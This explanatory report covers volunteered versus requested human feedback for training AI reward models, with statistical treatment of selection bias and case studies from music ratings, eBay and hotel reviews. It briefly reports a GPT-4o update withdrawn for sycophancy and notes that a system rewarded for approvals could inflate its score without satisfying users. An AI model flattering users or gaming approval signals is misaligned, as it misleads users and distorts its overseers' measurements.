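# Volunteered and requested human feedback, and what silence means when an AI system learns from people

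## What is the difference between feedback people volunteer and feedback they are asked for?

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems do. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, a function written by the designers gives each action a number called the reward, and the program learns to make the total reward as large as possible. This works well for a game with a score but badly for a household robot or a car in city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Nobody knows how to write the reward function for such tasks, and a function that leaves something out tends to produce behaviour that scores highly but misses the purpose.

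Having a person score every action an AI system takes would require enormous effort, learning would have to wait for each score, and people are poor at giving consistent numbers. The usual solution is a reward model, which learns from a limited amount of human feedback to predict how good people would judge a behaviour to be. The AI system then trains against these predictions.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees two pieces of behaviour, say two clips of a robot or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each piece a score R, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, connects the scores to the choice:

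P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives each piece a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because the formula gives probabilities, it can account for a person sometimes picking the worse piece.

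OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage for a chat assistant. The language model receives a prompt and writes several responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In many systems the two stages alternate, so people have new behaviour to judge. But people judge only a small part of what the system does. The reward model scores the rest by extrapolation, and the system learns from an extrapolated score exactly as it learns from a well-founded one. So it matters a good deal which behaviours people judged and how those behaviours came to be judged.

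### Who starts the exchange

In the textbook scheme, feedback enters the data only when the algorithm generates a query and a human "oracle" answers it. People who live with a robot or work with a chat assistant also give feedback without being asked. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 taxonomy by Yannick Metz and colleagues, sorts feedback along nine dimensions. One of them, engagement, separates reactive (requested) feedback, which answers a query from the system, from proactive (volunteered) feedback, which a person offers unprompted on an action or feature picked from the many available. A rating given in response to "Please rate the robot's behaviour from 1 to 5" is reactive, while a householder's instruction to stop and fetch the vacuum cleaner first is proactive.

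The taxonomy also has a formal version. The target of a piece of feedback is what the feedback is about, which can be a single action, a stretch of behaviour or a whole episode. Targets of requested feedback come from a distribution T, which the designers know because they built the procedure that selects them. Volunteered feedback instead has targets drawn from a human distribution T_H, which differs from T.

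In practice, designers need to know how feedback was selected to correct for it. If a query procedure shows some type of behaviour ten times as often as it should, the designers can give each answer about it a tenth of the weight. Nobody has the corresponding figures for T_H. A designer would have to estimate them from what people do, and people may change their habits in the meantime.

Metz and colleagues call the distribution of items shown to people the "target distribution", or T. Elsewhere in statistics, the target is the population one wants to be right about. To avoid confusion, this report distinguishes three distributions. From here on, the target distribution is the range of behaviours, with their frequencies, over which the reward model is meant to be right. The query distribution, Metz and colleagues' T, is the one from which the system draws the behaviours it asks about. The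 volunteering distribution, their T_H, covers the behaviours people choose to comment on without being asked.

Designers often deliberately make the query distribution differ from the target distribution. Because human answers are expensive, many systems use active learning, which selects the queries whose answers should teach the system the most. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, a common method is to query the cases where the reward model is least certain, such as those on which several separately trained copies disagree. Some methods also weight cases by how common they are, which brings the query distribution partly back toward the target.

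Suppose that 80% of an assistant's work is routine factual questions, 15% is programming and 5% is personal advice. The copies of the reward model disagree mostly about programming, so 60% of the requests for feedback are about programming. Users, meanwhile, comment mostly on the personal advice because it affects them most emotionally. Neither the requested feedback nor the volunteered comments match the mix of work the assistant does, and a reward model could fit every comment it received and still be wrong about most of that work.

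The formal version also omits the effect of people's opinions on whether they comment. T and T_H are distributions over behaviours, so a difference between them records only that people choose what to comment on. Suppose 1,000 people see the same answer, 900 like it and 100 dislike it, and 1% of those who like it and 20% of those who dislike it press a feedback button. The result is 9 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so most of the feedback is negative even though most people liked the answer. T and T_H cannot differ here because there is only one item. The skew comes from the response propensity, the probability that a given behaviour, seen by a given person, receives feedback. Controlling the queries determines which items come up, but not who replies.

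Volunteered and requested feedback are both scarce, which makes pooling them attractive. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) notes that several kinds of feedback used together may inform one another, but each may also carry its own biases.

### Explicit, implicit and some familiar cases

The distinction between volunteered and requested feedback is easily confused with an older one, between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is what a person communicates in order to give feedback, while implicit feedback is a by-product of something the person does for another reason. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why users of chat assistants give so little feedback, counts ratings and corrections as explicit, and clicks, skips and time spent on a page as implicit. This classification depends on what the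 person was trying to do, not on who began the exchange. Both explicit and implicit feedback are sometimes volunteered and sometimes requested.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | A user presses thumbs-down under a chat answer | A person grabs a robot's arm to save a glass |
| Requested | A user answers the prompt "which answer do you prefer?" | A system picks behaviours to show a person and reads the verdict from brain signals |

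Kaufmann and colleagues report work that fits the bottom right cell, in which a reward model learns from noisy brain signals and the algorithm actively chooses its queries. They classify it as critique, which they count as explicit feedback. The 2024 taxonomy classifies physiological signals as implicit because a statistical model has to turn the measurement into a judgement. Whether feedback counts as explicit therefore depends on the definition, while it is usually much easier to establish whether the system asked for it.

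Feedback from a thumbs-down button is volunteered, because the user decides which answers to judge. Metz and colleagues classify it that way. The button sits under every answer, so it could be called a standing request, but it doesn't single out any particular answer and nobody expects a reply. A prompt that shows two answers side by side and asks for a preference collects requested feedback, because the system chose the pair and the moment. One product can use both. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and also looked at side-by-side preferences when it tried the update on a small number of users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

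Paid labelling is the clearest case of requested feedback, because the employer chooses the items and the contract nearly guarantees an answer. Even so, labellers can sometimes decline to pick a winner. Some interfaces let them mark a pair "equally good", which designers commonly feed to the reward model as a fifty-fifty preference. Some also offer "incomparable", but designers usually drop those pairs from the data.

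A person intervenes when they stop, correct or take over from a system while it acts, for example by grabbing a robot's arm and pushing it away from a glass. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes such a push as information that people "leak" about what they want. On this view, the robot should change its present motion and also revise its general estimate of the person's preferences, so that it keeps away from the glass next time. After an intervention, the learner can only estimate what the robot would have done, whereas when somebody edits a finished piece of work, the original is there for comparison.

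Coding assistants put the two routes next to each other on one screen. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a page of documentation for its coding assistant Claude Code, users can send a report whenever they like with a feedback command, and from time to time they also see the question "How is Claude doing this session?". A setting fixes how often the question appears, as a probability between 0 and 1, so part of the query distribution is literally a number in a configuration file. No such setting exists for the command. (Anthropic does not use the survey answers to train its models, so in this case the requested feedback measures satisfaction and goes no further.)

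### Three ways to hear nothing

Most behaviour draws no feedback by either route, and the absence has more than one source.

People sometimes give no feedback because they didn't see what the system did, so they have no judgement to withhold. For example, a robot may vacuum while the family is out, or a coding assistant may run through forty intermediate steps and its user may read only the last one.

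Users of chat assistants must very often read a response and give no feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset built by automatically searching 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations for critiques and preferences in the users' own words. The search found some in 38,992 conversations, fewer than 4%. It covered only what users typed, so it would have missed anyone who pressed a feedback button or left in disgust, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the silent users were content.

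Some users stay silent for reasons that have little to do with being satisfied. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and grouped their obstacles to giving feedback into four categories: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. A user may be unable to check an answer, or may know that something is wrong but be unable to describe it. The paper also draws on a general account from organisational psychology, in which people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the mental effort, time and social discomfort. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle is, but they do show that a person can think poorly of an answer and move on without giving feedback.

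When a user closes a survey or ignores it, there is still a record of which item the learner asked about and when. Claude Code's survey has a "Dismiss" button, and Anthropic counts pressing it as a response, so a refusal can be recorded differently from inattention. With unrequested feedback, there is no such record. If nobody presses a button, the log looks the same whether somebody read the answer with irritation or nobody read it at all.

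### Silent agreement

Metz and colleagues discuss how a learner should interpret missing feedback in only one sentence, which says that "non-engagement can be interpreted as silent agreement" and that the feedback which does arrive then needs appropriate weight. Oddly, the sentence opens by restricting the point to people "not being able to give feedback". They can hardly have meant this, since the silence of someone who cannot object is not agreement. The interpretation is plausible only for people who could have given feedback.

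Doing nothing can be evidence about what a person wants if it is treated as a choice, as Jeon and colleagues propose. In their model, someone watching a robot can either switch it off, which stands for the robot freezing where it is, or do nothing, which stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The person tends to choose the option with the better outcome, and does so more reliably when the difference between the outcomes is larger.

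However, letting the robot finish is evidence only that the householder preferred this to stopping it. They may think the cleaning mediocre and still prefer it to a motionless robot in the middle of the carpet. Jeon and colleagues also warn that an unstated set of options is risky, because nobody observes it and the learner may get it wrong. For example, the learner may assume that the householder could have switched the robot off when they were actually in the garden.

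Silence counts as agreement only if the person saw the behaviour, could tell whether it was good, knew how to object, and thought objecting was worth the trouble. Users who cannot verify an answer cannot tell whether it is good, so their silence does not count as agreement. The person's habits also matter. If someone praises good work and says nothing about bad work, their silence is a sign of disapproval. Silence is evidence of approval only when people who approve are more likely to stay silent than people who disapprove, and the larger that difference, the stronger the evidence.

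In their 2024 taxonomy, Metz and colleagues suggest that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down indicates a very positive or very negative reaction, compared with an answer to a direct query. They have not measured this. If they are right, the people who press nothing are either mildly satisfied or mildly annoyed, and reading their silence as agreement would count the annoyed among the satisfied. How often real users meet the conditions for silent agreement is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a kitchen robot and a chat window.

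## How far does volunteered feedback stray from what people as a whole think?

Volunteered feedback would match general opinion if people voiced every judgement equally often. They don't, and a short calculation gives the size of the error. Take every behaviour of a system together with the judgement that the person who met it would give, and write p(behaviour, judgement) for how common each combination is. The chance that a combination comes up and the person also says something is p(spoke | behaviour, judgement) × p(behaviour, judgement), where the vertical bar means "given". A learner receives only the cases in which somebody spoke. Dividing by p(spoke), the overall share of cases with feedback, therefore gives the mix that arrives:

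p(behaviour, judgement | spoke) = p(spoke | behaviour, judgement) × p(behaviour, judgement) / p(spoke)

The reward model should learn p(behaviour, judgement), but its data follow the left-hand side, p(behaviour, judgement | spoke). The two differ when p(spoke | behaviour, judgement), the response propensity averaged over people, is higher for some combinations of behaviour and judgement than for others. Dividing by p(spoke) only makes the shares add up to one. If the propensity is the same for every combination, it cancels, and the volunteered sample is small but representative.

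Suppose that a chat assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 satisfy the user and 2,000 do not.

| | Approvals | Complaints | Positive share of reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users react 1% of the time, dissatisfied users 5% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Satisfied users react 5% of the time, dissatisfied users 1% | 400 | 20 | 95% |

The true approval rate is 80% in both rows. The ratio of approvals to complaints in the feedback equals the true ratio, 4 to 1, multiplied by the ratio of the two response propensities. A factor of one fifth turns 4 to 1 into 0.8 to 1, and a factor of five turns it into 20 to 1. More feedback would not correct the error, and would only make a designer more confident in the wrong figure. With 100,000 answers, the first row would have 800 approvals and 1,000 complaints, which is still 44% approval.

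We also can't work out how many answers satisfied people from the reactions alone. The same 80 approvals and 100 complaints would arrive if only 5,000 answers satisfied people, 1.6% of those drew an approval, and 2% of the rest drew a complaint.

### When missing judgements do harm

The statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin classified missing data by what affects whether a value is missing. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (2009), Marlin and Zemel apply this scheme to recommender systems, which predict the songs or films a person will like. Let X be the complete table of judgements, including those nobody gave, and R the record of which were given.

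Judgements are missing completely at random when P(R | X) = P(R), meaning that the pattern of gaps does not depend on the judgements. This would happen if every user reacted to every answer and a faulty server then lost 98% of the reactions at random. Apart from chance variation, 80% of the remaining reactions would be positive.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name for a weaker condition, P(R | X) = P(R | X observed), under which the gaps may depend on what is on record but not on the hidden judgements. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are about programming, and 90% of those satisfy users, while the other half are personal advice, and 70% of those do. Users react to 1% of the programming answers and 4% of the advice, whatever they think of them. The designers then receive 45 approvals and 5 complaints about programming, and 140 approvals and 60 complaints about advice. Pooled, these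 reactions are 74% positive. But the share within each topic is right, and the designers can see from the log how common each topic is, so they can average 90% and 70% to recover the true 80%. In general, maximum likelihood (choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable) gives unbiased results under this condition even if it ignores the gaps, because the factor that describes who spoke doesn't depend on the hidden judgements and so drops out of the calculation.

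When that condition fails, the data are missing not at random. This happens in the 10,000-answer example because how likely a user is to react depends on their satisfaction, and the log doesn't record how satisfied silent users were. Sorting the answers by topic won't help if satisfied and dissatisfied users still react at different rates within each topic.

Whether people volunteer feedback often depends on their opinion, so the missing opinions are usually not missing at random. According to *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), a study of online ratings and reviews, people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post than people with moderate ones. If so, volunteered feedback underrepresents moderate opinions, and even if its average happened to match the average for everyone, it would not show how many people were lukewarm.

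### Who speaks, about what, and when

The propensity varies for several reasons at once, and a designer who corrects for one of them may leave the others untouched.

Some people comment far more than others, and their habits of judgement differ. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) compares users of the review site Yelp by how many ratings they have posted. Those with fewer than five give mostly five stars, with a second large peak at one star. Among more active users the peak moves to four stars. Generous raters, whose average is above 4.33, hand out five stars overwhelmingly, while those averaging below 3.38 spread their ratings almost evenly over the scale. The make-up of the group that speaks can therefore shift the average without any change in the restaurants. (These are all people who posted something, so the comparison leaves out those who never do.)

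People also choose which things to comment on. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (2015) reports that in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, films with more ratings tend to have higher average ratings. The association is sizeable given how closely the films are bunched, with half of the ratings in one version of the data lying between 2.8 and 3.6. A probable reason for the association is that people watch, and then rate, films they expect to enjoy.

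When feedback is collected also affects how representative it is. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, plotted when buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay posted their comments. Praise came fairly soon after the sale and complaints came later, since a trader with a problem usually waits for a late parcel or argues with the other side before giving up. Counting only the first week's comments would therefore miss a larger share of the complaints than of the praise. Feedback on a coding assistant could be skewed in the same way if a fault in its work is discovered only a month later.

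These kinds of selection are hard to tell apart by looking at the shape of the data. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes selection in which the chance that a rating is given (its propensity) depends only on the item from selection in which it depends only on the rating. Either kind can produce the pattern usually associated with the other. If people rate what they like and only a few items are good, those items collect most of the ratings and look merely popular. If people rate whatever is popular and popular items happen to be better, people seem to be holding back their criticism. In the paper's simulations, corrections based on one factor worked only when that factor dominated. A correction using both worked throughout, but it needed much more data because it has to estimate a propensity for each combination of item and rating.

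### Songs people chose and songs they were given

Measuring the filter directly requires the same people's judgements on items they did not choose. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected such judgements from listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service. Listeners could give the song playing one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the station played them next. In August and September 2006, 35,786 of them joined a study in which each rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000 and could hear a thirty-second clip of each. The researchers compared the assigned ratings with the volunteered ones for 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs on the list.

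Four and five stars were many times rarer among the assigned songs than among the songs people chose to rate. Marlin and colleagues also compared the two sets of ratings song by song, and the distributions still differed markedly for most songs, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because people volunteer ratings for better songs. People also do not seem to have judged songs differently when asked. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well.

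When asked, 64.85% of the participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. They also reported how often they rated songs they hated, disliked, felt neutral about, liked or loved. The table shows those answers beside the researchers' estimates of how likely a listener was to have rated a given song on the list, depending on how many stars the listener would give it.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Stars | Estimated chance that the listener has rated it |
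|---|---|---|---|
| Hate it | 77.56% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Don't like it | 64.20% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 36.50% | 3 | 2.7% |
| Like it | 72.57% | 4 | 6.3% |
| Love it | 93.91% | 5 | 22.5% |

The estimates come from rearranging the selection formula. The propensity for five stars, for example, is the share of all listener–song pairs that have a volunteered five-star rating, divided by the share that would get five stars if everyone rated every song. Volunteered ratings can't supply the second share, so it comes from the assigned ratings. If listeners rated every song and gave each number of stars equally often, the true average would be 3. With these propensities, though, 66% of the volunteered ratings would be five stars, and the average volunteered rating would be 4.4.

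The two halves of the table are inconsistent about hated songs. Listeners say they rate these songs very often, more often than songs they feel neutral about, yet hardly any one-star ratings appear. The likely explanation is that the question concerned only songs people hear, while the estimate covers the whole list, heard or not, and listeners steer their stations away from music they dislike. The propensity therefore combines the chance of encountering an item with the chance of commenting on it after encountering it. Most of the silence about a hated song probably comes from people who never heard it.

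Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the gap, the ratings could in principle be missing at random given everything else on record. For example, a listener's other ratings might reveal a taste for jazz that explains both which songs the listener rated and how highly. They consider the comparison and the survey answers together to be compelling, though not conclusive, evidence against this possibility.

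They then tested whether ignoring the filter makes predictions worse. They trained two models on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and had them predict 50,000 assigned ones. Both models grouped listeners with similar tastes, but only one took into account how the ratings had come about, by including the propensities in the table. Including them cut the average error by more than 40%, from 1.21 stars to 0.71. Giving the model without propensities more groups improved its fit to the training data but made its predictions for the assigned songs slightly worse.

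The propensities used in that test came from 400 other listeners who had rated assigned songs. When the researchers had the model learn propensities along with tastes, using those figures as a prior estimate, it still beat the model that ignored the filter but did much worse than the best result. In the fitted model, nearly all the missing ratings were two-star opinions. As with the 10,000 answers, many combinations of opinion and propensity fit volunteered ratings well, and training can produce an absurd one.

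A designer who tests only on volunteered feedback will not notice the problem and can pick the wrong model. Marlin and Zemel found that the simple grouping model that ignored selection predicted held-out volunteered ratings significantly better than the models that allowed for it. On ratings of assigned songs, the models that allowed for selection did better. The Yahoo! data remain a standard test for corrections of this kind, and *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) is a recent paper that uses them.

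### Estimating the silent from 51,062 auctions

Without assigned items, a designer needs some other source of information. Marlin's 2008 doctoral thesis recounts a proof by the statistician Glonek that shows one way to get it. Return to the 10,000 answers, with programming satisfying 90% of the time and advice 70%, and let satisfied users react 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%. The designers see 45 approvals and 25 complaints about programming, and 35 approvals and 75 complaints about advice. Call the unknown propensities a for satisfied users and c for dissatisfied ones. Approvals divided by a give the number of satisfied users, complaints divided by c give the number of dissatisfied users, and together these must account for all 5,000 answers on each topic:

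45/a + 25/c = 5,000

35/a + 75/c = 5,000

The only solution is a = 1% and c = 5%, which puts the number of satisfied users at 8,000. Silent users contribute to this result because the equations use the total number of answers, not only the reactions. The method fails if both topics satisfy users equally often, because the two equations then become one. It also requires a and c to be the same for both topics. If people complain more readily about bad advice than about bad code, the equations will usually still have a solution, but it will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the counts.

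Dellarocas and Wood did something similar with eBay, using the other party to the sale in place of the example's topics. In 2002, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, or say nothing. The data cover 51,062 rare-coin auctions that ended in a sale. Buyers commented on 68% of them and sellers on 77%, and about 99% of each side's comments were positive.

Their simplest model assumes that each side privately has a good, mediocre or bad experience, and then either reports it truthfully or stays silent. Nobody posts praise after a bad purchase. Given these assumptions, a sale on which both sides comment reveals both experiences, and its frequency is a simple product. For example:

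P(both post positive) = P(good for both) × P(satisfied buyer posts) × P(satisfied seller posts)

When only the buyer comments on a sale, the buyer's experience is known but the seller's could be any of three, so the frequency of this pattern is a sum of three products, one for each possibility. Each side has four options, which makes 16 patterns, including the one where both are silent. The 16 frequencies add up to one, so only 15 are independent, and there are 14 independent unknowns. Dellarocas and Wood prove that this is enough for a unique solution. They also prove that there is no unique solution if traders may report anything after any experience.

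Silence from both sides of a sale carries information. If buyers and sellers had stayed silent independently of each other, both would have been silent in about 7% of sales, but both were silent in 11.8%. In the simplest model, the excess can only come from sales that disappointed both sides. It could also arise because some people comment only after the other side has. A fuller model therefore allows one side's comment to change how likely the other is to comment. Recording who commented first raises the number of patterns to 25, but the fuller model has 33 unknowns, too many to solve for from the patterns alone. To make it solvable, Dellarocas and Wood also use the date of each comment, assuming that people take different lengths of time to report good, mediocre and bad experiences.

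| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of sales | Estimated chance of commenting when the seller has not | Share of buyers' posted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% | 98.98% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% | 0.47% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% | 0.55% |

On these figures, roughly a fifth of buyers were disappointed, and almost none of them said so. Very dissatisfied buyers were about as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones, although there were so few of them that their true rate could be anywhere between 52% and 97%. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* would predict the low rate of feedback from buyers in the middle. The pattern also fits the suggestion by Metz and colleagues that optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons capture mostly strong reactions.

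Reciprocity, or answering like with like, was strong. Once a seller had posted praise, satisfied buyers who had not yet commented did so at 3.3 times the previous rate, while mildly dissatisfied buyers posted neutral comments at only 0.37 times the previous rate. Very dissatisfied buyers became 2.5 times as quick to complain. Dellarocas and Wood attribute this to a rule that let sellers comment only once, which meant that a seller who had already posted could not retaliate. Sellers who had a bad experience reported it at 5.3 times the usual rate if they had received a negative comment.

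The 20.4% estimate amounts to more than 10,000 sales, but buyers posted only 163 neutral comments. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that people either report truthfully or stay silent. Dellarocas and Wood defend this assumption by arguing that most traders never meet again and have little to gain from lying, but they still advise caution, and their own results give a reason to be careful. A mildly disappointed buyer who withholds a neutral comment after receiving praise might well return the praise instead, and the model assumes this never happens. If we assume only that the posted reports are honest, the share of satisfied buyers could be anywhere from 67%, if all the silent buyers were unhappy, to 99%, if they were all content. For the chat assistant with 80 approvals and 100 complaints, the range is much wider, from 0.8% to 99%.

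### Counting every sale

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used eBay's internal records to check what silent buyers did next. Among more than 44 million sales in October 2011, 0.39% drew negative feedback, but over 1% led to a formal dispute, which takes a buyer much more effort than a bad rating. This confirms that many unhappy buyers leave no negative feedback, but not that a fifth of buyers are unhappy.

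eBay showed buyers a score called "percent positive", which divided a seller's positive ratings by all the seller's ratings. The median was 100%, so the score hardly distinguished one seller from another. Nosko and Tadelis instead divided positive ratings by all sales, rated or not, and called the result "effective percent positive". Two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative both score 99% on eBay's measure. If one has made 120 sales and the other 150, their effective scores are 82.5% and 66%, because 20 of the first seller's buyers and 50 of the second's left no rating. Across eBay, the median effective score was 67%, and scores varied widely.

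In the terms of the selection formula, a seller's effective score is the share of satisfied buyers multiplied by the chance that a satisfied buyer leaves feedback. A score of 66% therefore doesn't mean that 34% of buyers were unhappy, since the 34% can include satisfied buyers who left no feedback. The score compares two sellers fairly only if their satisfied buyers are equally likely to leave feedback. In the 10,000-answer example, users are equally satisfied in both rows, but approvals make up 0.8% of all answers in one and 4% in the other.

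Nosko and Tadelis tested whether the effective score measures quality in practice by following 935,326 people who had joined eBay in 2011 through some 15 million purchases. Buyers could not see or work out the score, so they could not have chosen sellers by it. Buying from a seller in the top quarter of scores rather than the bottom quarter made a buyer about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days, after allowing for price, type of product, the seller's visible ratings and the buyer's experience. The effect was much larger for newcomers than for people who had made hundreds of purchases, as one would expect if newcomers were still making up their minds about the site.

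They then ran a field experiment. From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, eBay's search engine ranked sellers with high effective scores further up the page for a random 10% of its American traffic. The random assignment was by browser, and some people use several, so the analysis kept only users who had searched from a single one. That left about 1.26 million people with the new ranking and 11.5 million with the usual one. With the new ranking, the average purchase came from a seller with a slightly higher effective score (62.27% instead of 61.57%). People were no less likely to buy during the experiment, so the new ranking does not seem to have hidden what they were looking for.

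Of the people who saw the changed ranking, 61.85% bought again within 180 days, against 61.55% of the others. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is statistically significant, but it shrinks to 0.1 when the analysis allows for users' earlier purchases and searches. That is a large drop for a randomised experiment, and Nosko and Tadelis attribute it to small chance differences between the groups. Using the smaller figure, ten more points of effective score would raise the chance of return by about 1.6 percentage points, close to the 1.4 they had found among the new buyers of 2011. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is good evidence that a seller's silent sales give information about quality, even though nobody knows what any single silent buyer thought.

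### What does not carry over from eBay

Users of a chat assistant or a household robot may not complain more freely than eBay's buyers did, even though they do not risk a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, yet the figures from 2011 still show far more disputes than negative ratings. Buyers still had some reason to fear retaliation, since some sellers went on pestering their critics by other means, and Nosko and Tadelis mention one buyer whom a seller sued. But complaining also takes effort, even when nobody can retaliate.

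Users of AI systems also lack a motive for praise that eBay buyers may have had. Dellarocas and Wood suspect that satisfied buyers commented so often partly because they hoped for a good rating in return. Without that hope, a satisfied user of an AI system may not leave feedback. The skew towards praise on eBay is therefore a poor guide to reaction buttons in chat assistants, where dissatisfied users may be more likely to respond than satisfied ones.

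The method of Dellarocas and Wood does not work for feedback on AI systems, because it needs a second party who reports on the same event, and an AI system does not give an independent report on how the exchange went for its own side. The method stopped working on eBay itself in 2008, when sellers could no longer give buyers negative ratings.

Counting silent cases is easier to apply to an AI assistant, because its operator knows how many answers it has delivered and can divide approvals by that number. The result will be harder to interpret than on eBay, where about two thirds of buyers leave feedback and presumably nearly all buyers open the parcel, whereas many of an assistant's answers may go unread.

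Rewarding a high score is also risky. Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay to use their score only behind the scenes because they expected that sellers who knew of it would harass buyers into leaving feedback. Similarly, if designers train an AI system to collect as many approvals per answer as possible, it can raise its score without satisfying more users, by getting more of those who are already satisfied to register their approval.

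## Does asking people remove the bias?

Asking brings in people whom volunteered feedback tends to miss, especially those with moderate opinions. The clearest evidence comes from Karaman (2021), *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, which studied 389,789 guests of a hotel group. All of them had rated their stay from 1 to 10 in a private survey, so the group knew their opinions whether or not they posted a public review. As soon as they finished the survey, the group asked a random quarter of them to post a review on its website too. The others could still post one without being asked. The chances in the table come from the statistical model Karaman fitted to the data.

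| Private rating | Chance of posting when not asked | Chance of posting when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request, the least satisfied guests were more than six times as likely to post as guests who gave a 7. With a request, they were 1.6 times as likely. To measure the overall mismatch between reviewers and all survey takers, Karaman used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two groups have the same mix of ratings:

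sum over all ratings of (share among all guests) × log(share among all guests / share among reviewers)

It was 0.078 for guests who posted unasked and 0.016 for those who posted on request.

Asking did not make the average more accurate, though. In a simulation of a typical hotel, all guests together gave the equivalent of 4.41 stars, reviewers who had not been asked gave 4.50, and reviewers who had been asked gave 4.52. Very satisfied guests were the largest group, and they were overrepresented in both sets of reviewers. Asking did bring the variance of the ratings closer to the 0.69 for all guests, since it was 0.90 for unasked reviewers and 0.63 for asked ones. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this improvement.

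Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, compared 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Customers who wrote unprompted gave 3.88 stars on average, and those who wrote after an email request gave 4.3, mainly because fewer of them gave one or two stars. Askalidis and Malthouse conclude that requests make reviews more representative. That is plausible, but the retailers had no ratings from customers who stayed silent, and in Karaman's study the reviewers who had been asked were more positive than the guests as a whole. The true average could therefore lie between 3.88 and 4.3 or outside that range. The two groups also differed in that all the emailed reviewers were verified buyers and almost none of the others were.

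Requests did protect reviewers from the influence of earlier reviews, because the email led to a page that showed none. Their ratings stayed level over time, while volunteers, who saw what others had written, gave gradually lower ratings as a product's reviews accumulated. But the requested reviews were about half as long (160 characters against 300), so the retailer probably learned less from each one about what was right or wrong with the product.

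Asking may also change what people volunteer. Askalidis and Malthouse found no sign of this. Unprompted reviews fell from 30 a day to 19 after the emails began, but Askalidis and Malthouse expected such a fall anyway, based on the previous year's figures. However, according to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025), a programme that let hotels collect reviews for the travel site TripAdvisor raised the total number of reviews but reduced the number that guests wrote unprompted, and made reviews more general and abstract.

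Karaman reports a related shift between websites. The hotel group first tried its requests for one week, and over the following months the American hotels in the trial received 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor than expected from comparison hotels. The effect is surprisingly large for one week of requests, and no other star rating changed significantly, so chance may have played a part. Still, a designer who adds a survey to a product can't assume that the product's complaint button will keep collecting the same complaints.

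### Which cases the system asks about

The hotel group chose whom to ask at random. Active learning deliberately favours uncertain cases, which biases the sample even if everybody answers honestly.

Suppose 80% of an assistant's work is routine questions and 20% is programming, and users approve of 95% of the routine answers and 70% of the programming answers. Overall approval is 90%. The reward model's predictions are less certain for programming, so 600 of its 1,000 queries are about programming and 400 are about routine questions. If everyone answers, the designers receive 420 approvals for programming and 380 for routine answers, for an approval rate of 80%.

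They can correct this by dividing each topic's share of the target distribution by its share of the query distribution, and weighting the topic's answers by the result. Programming answers get a weight of 20/60, or one third, and routine answers get 80/40, or 2. The weighted approvals come to 420/3 + 380 × 2 = 900 out of a weighted total of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 90%.

Real systems usually choose one item at a time from a fixed pool, never ask about the same item twice, and change their preferences as they learn. Simple ratios are then no longer exactly right. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that are:

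v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

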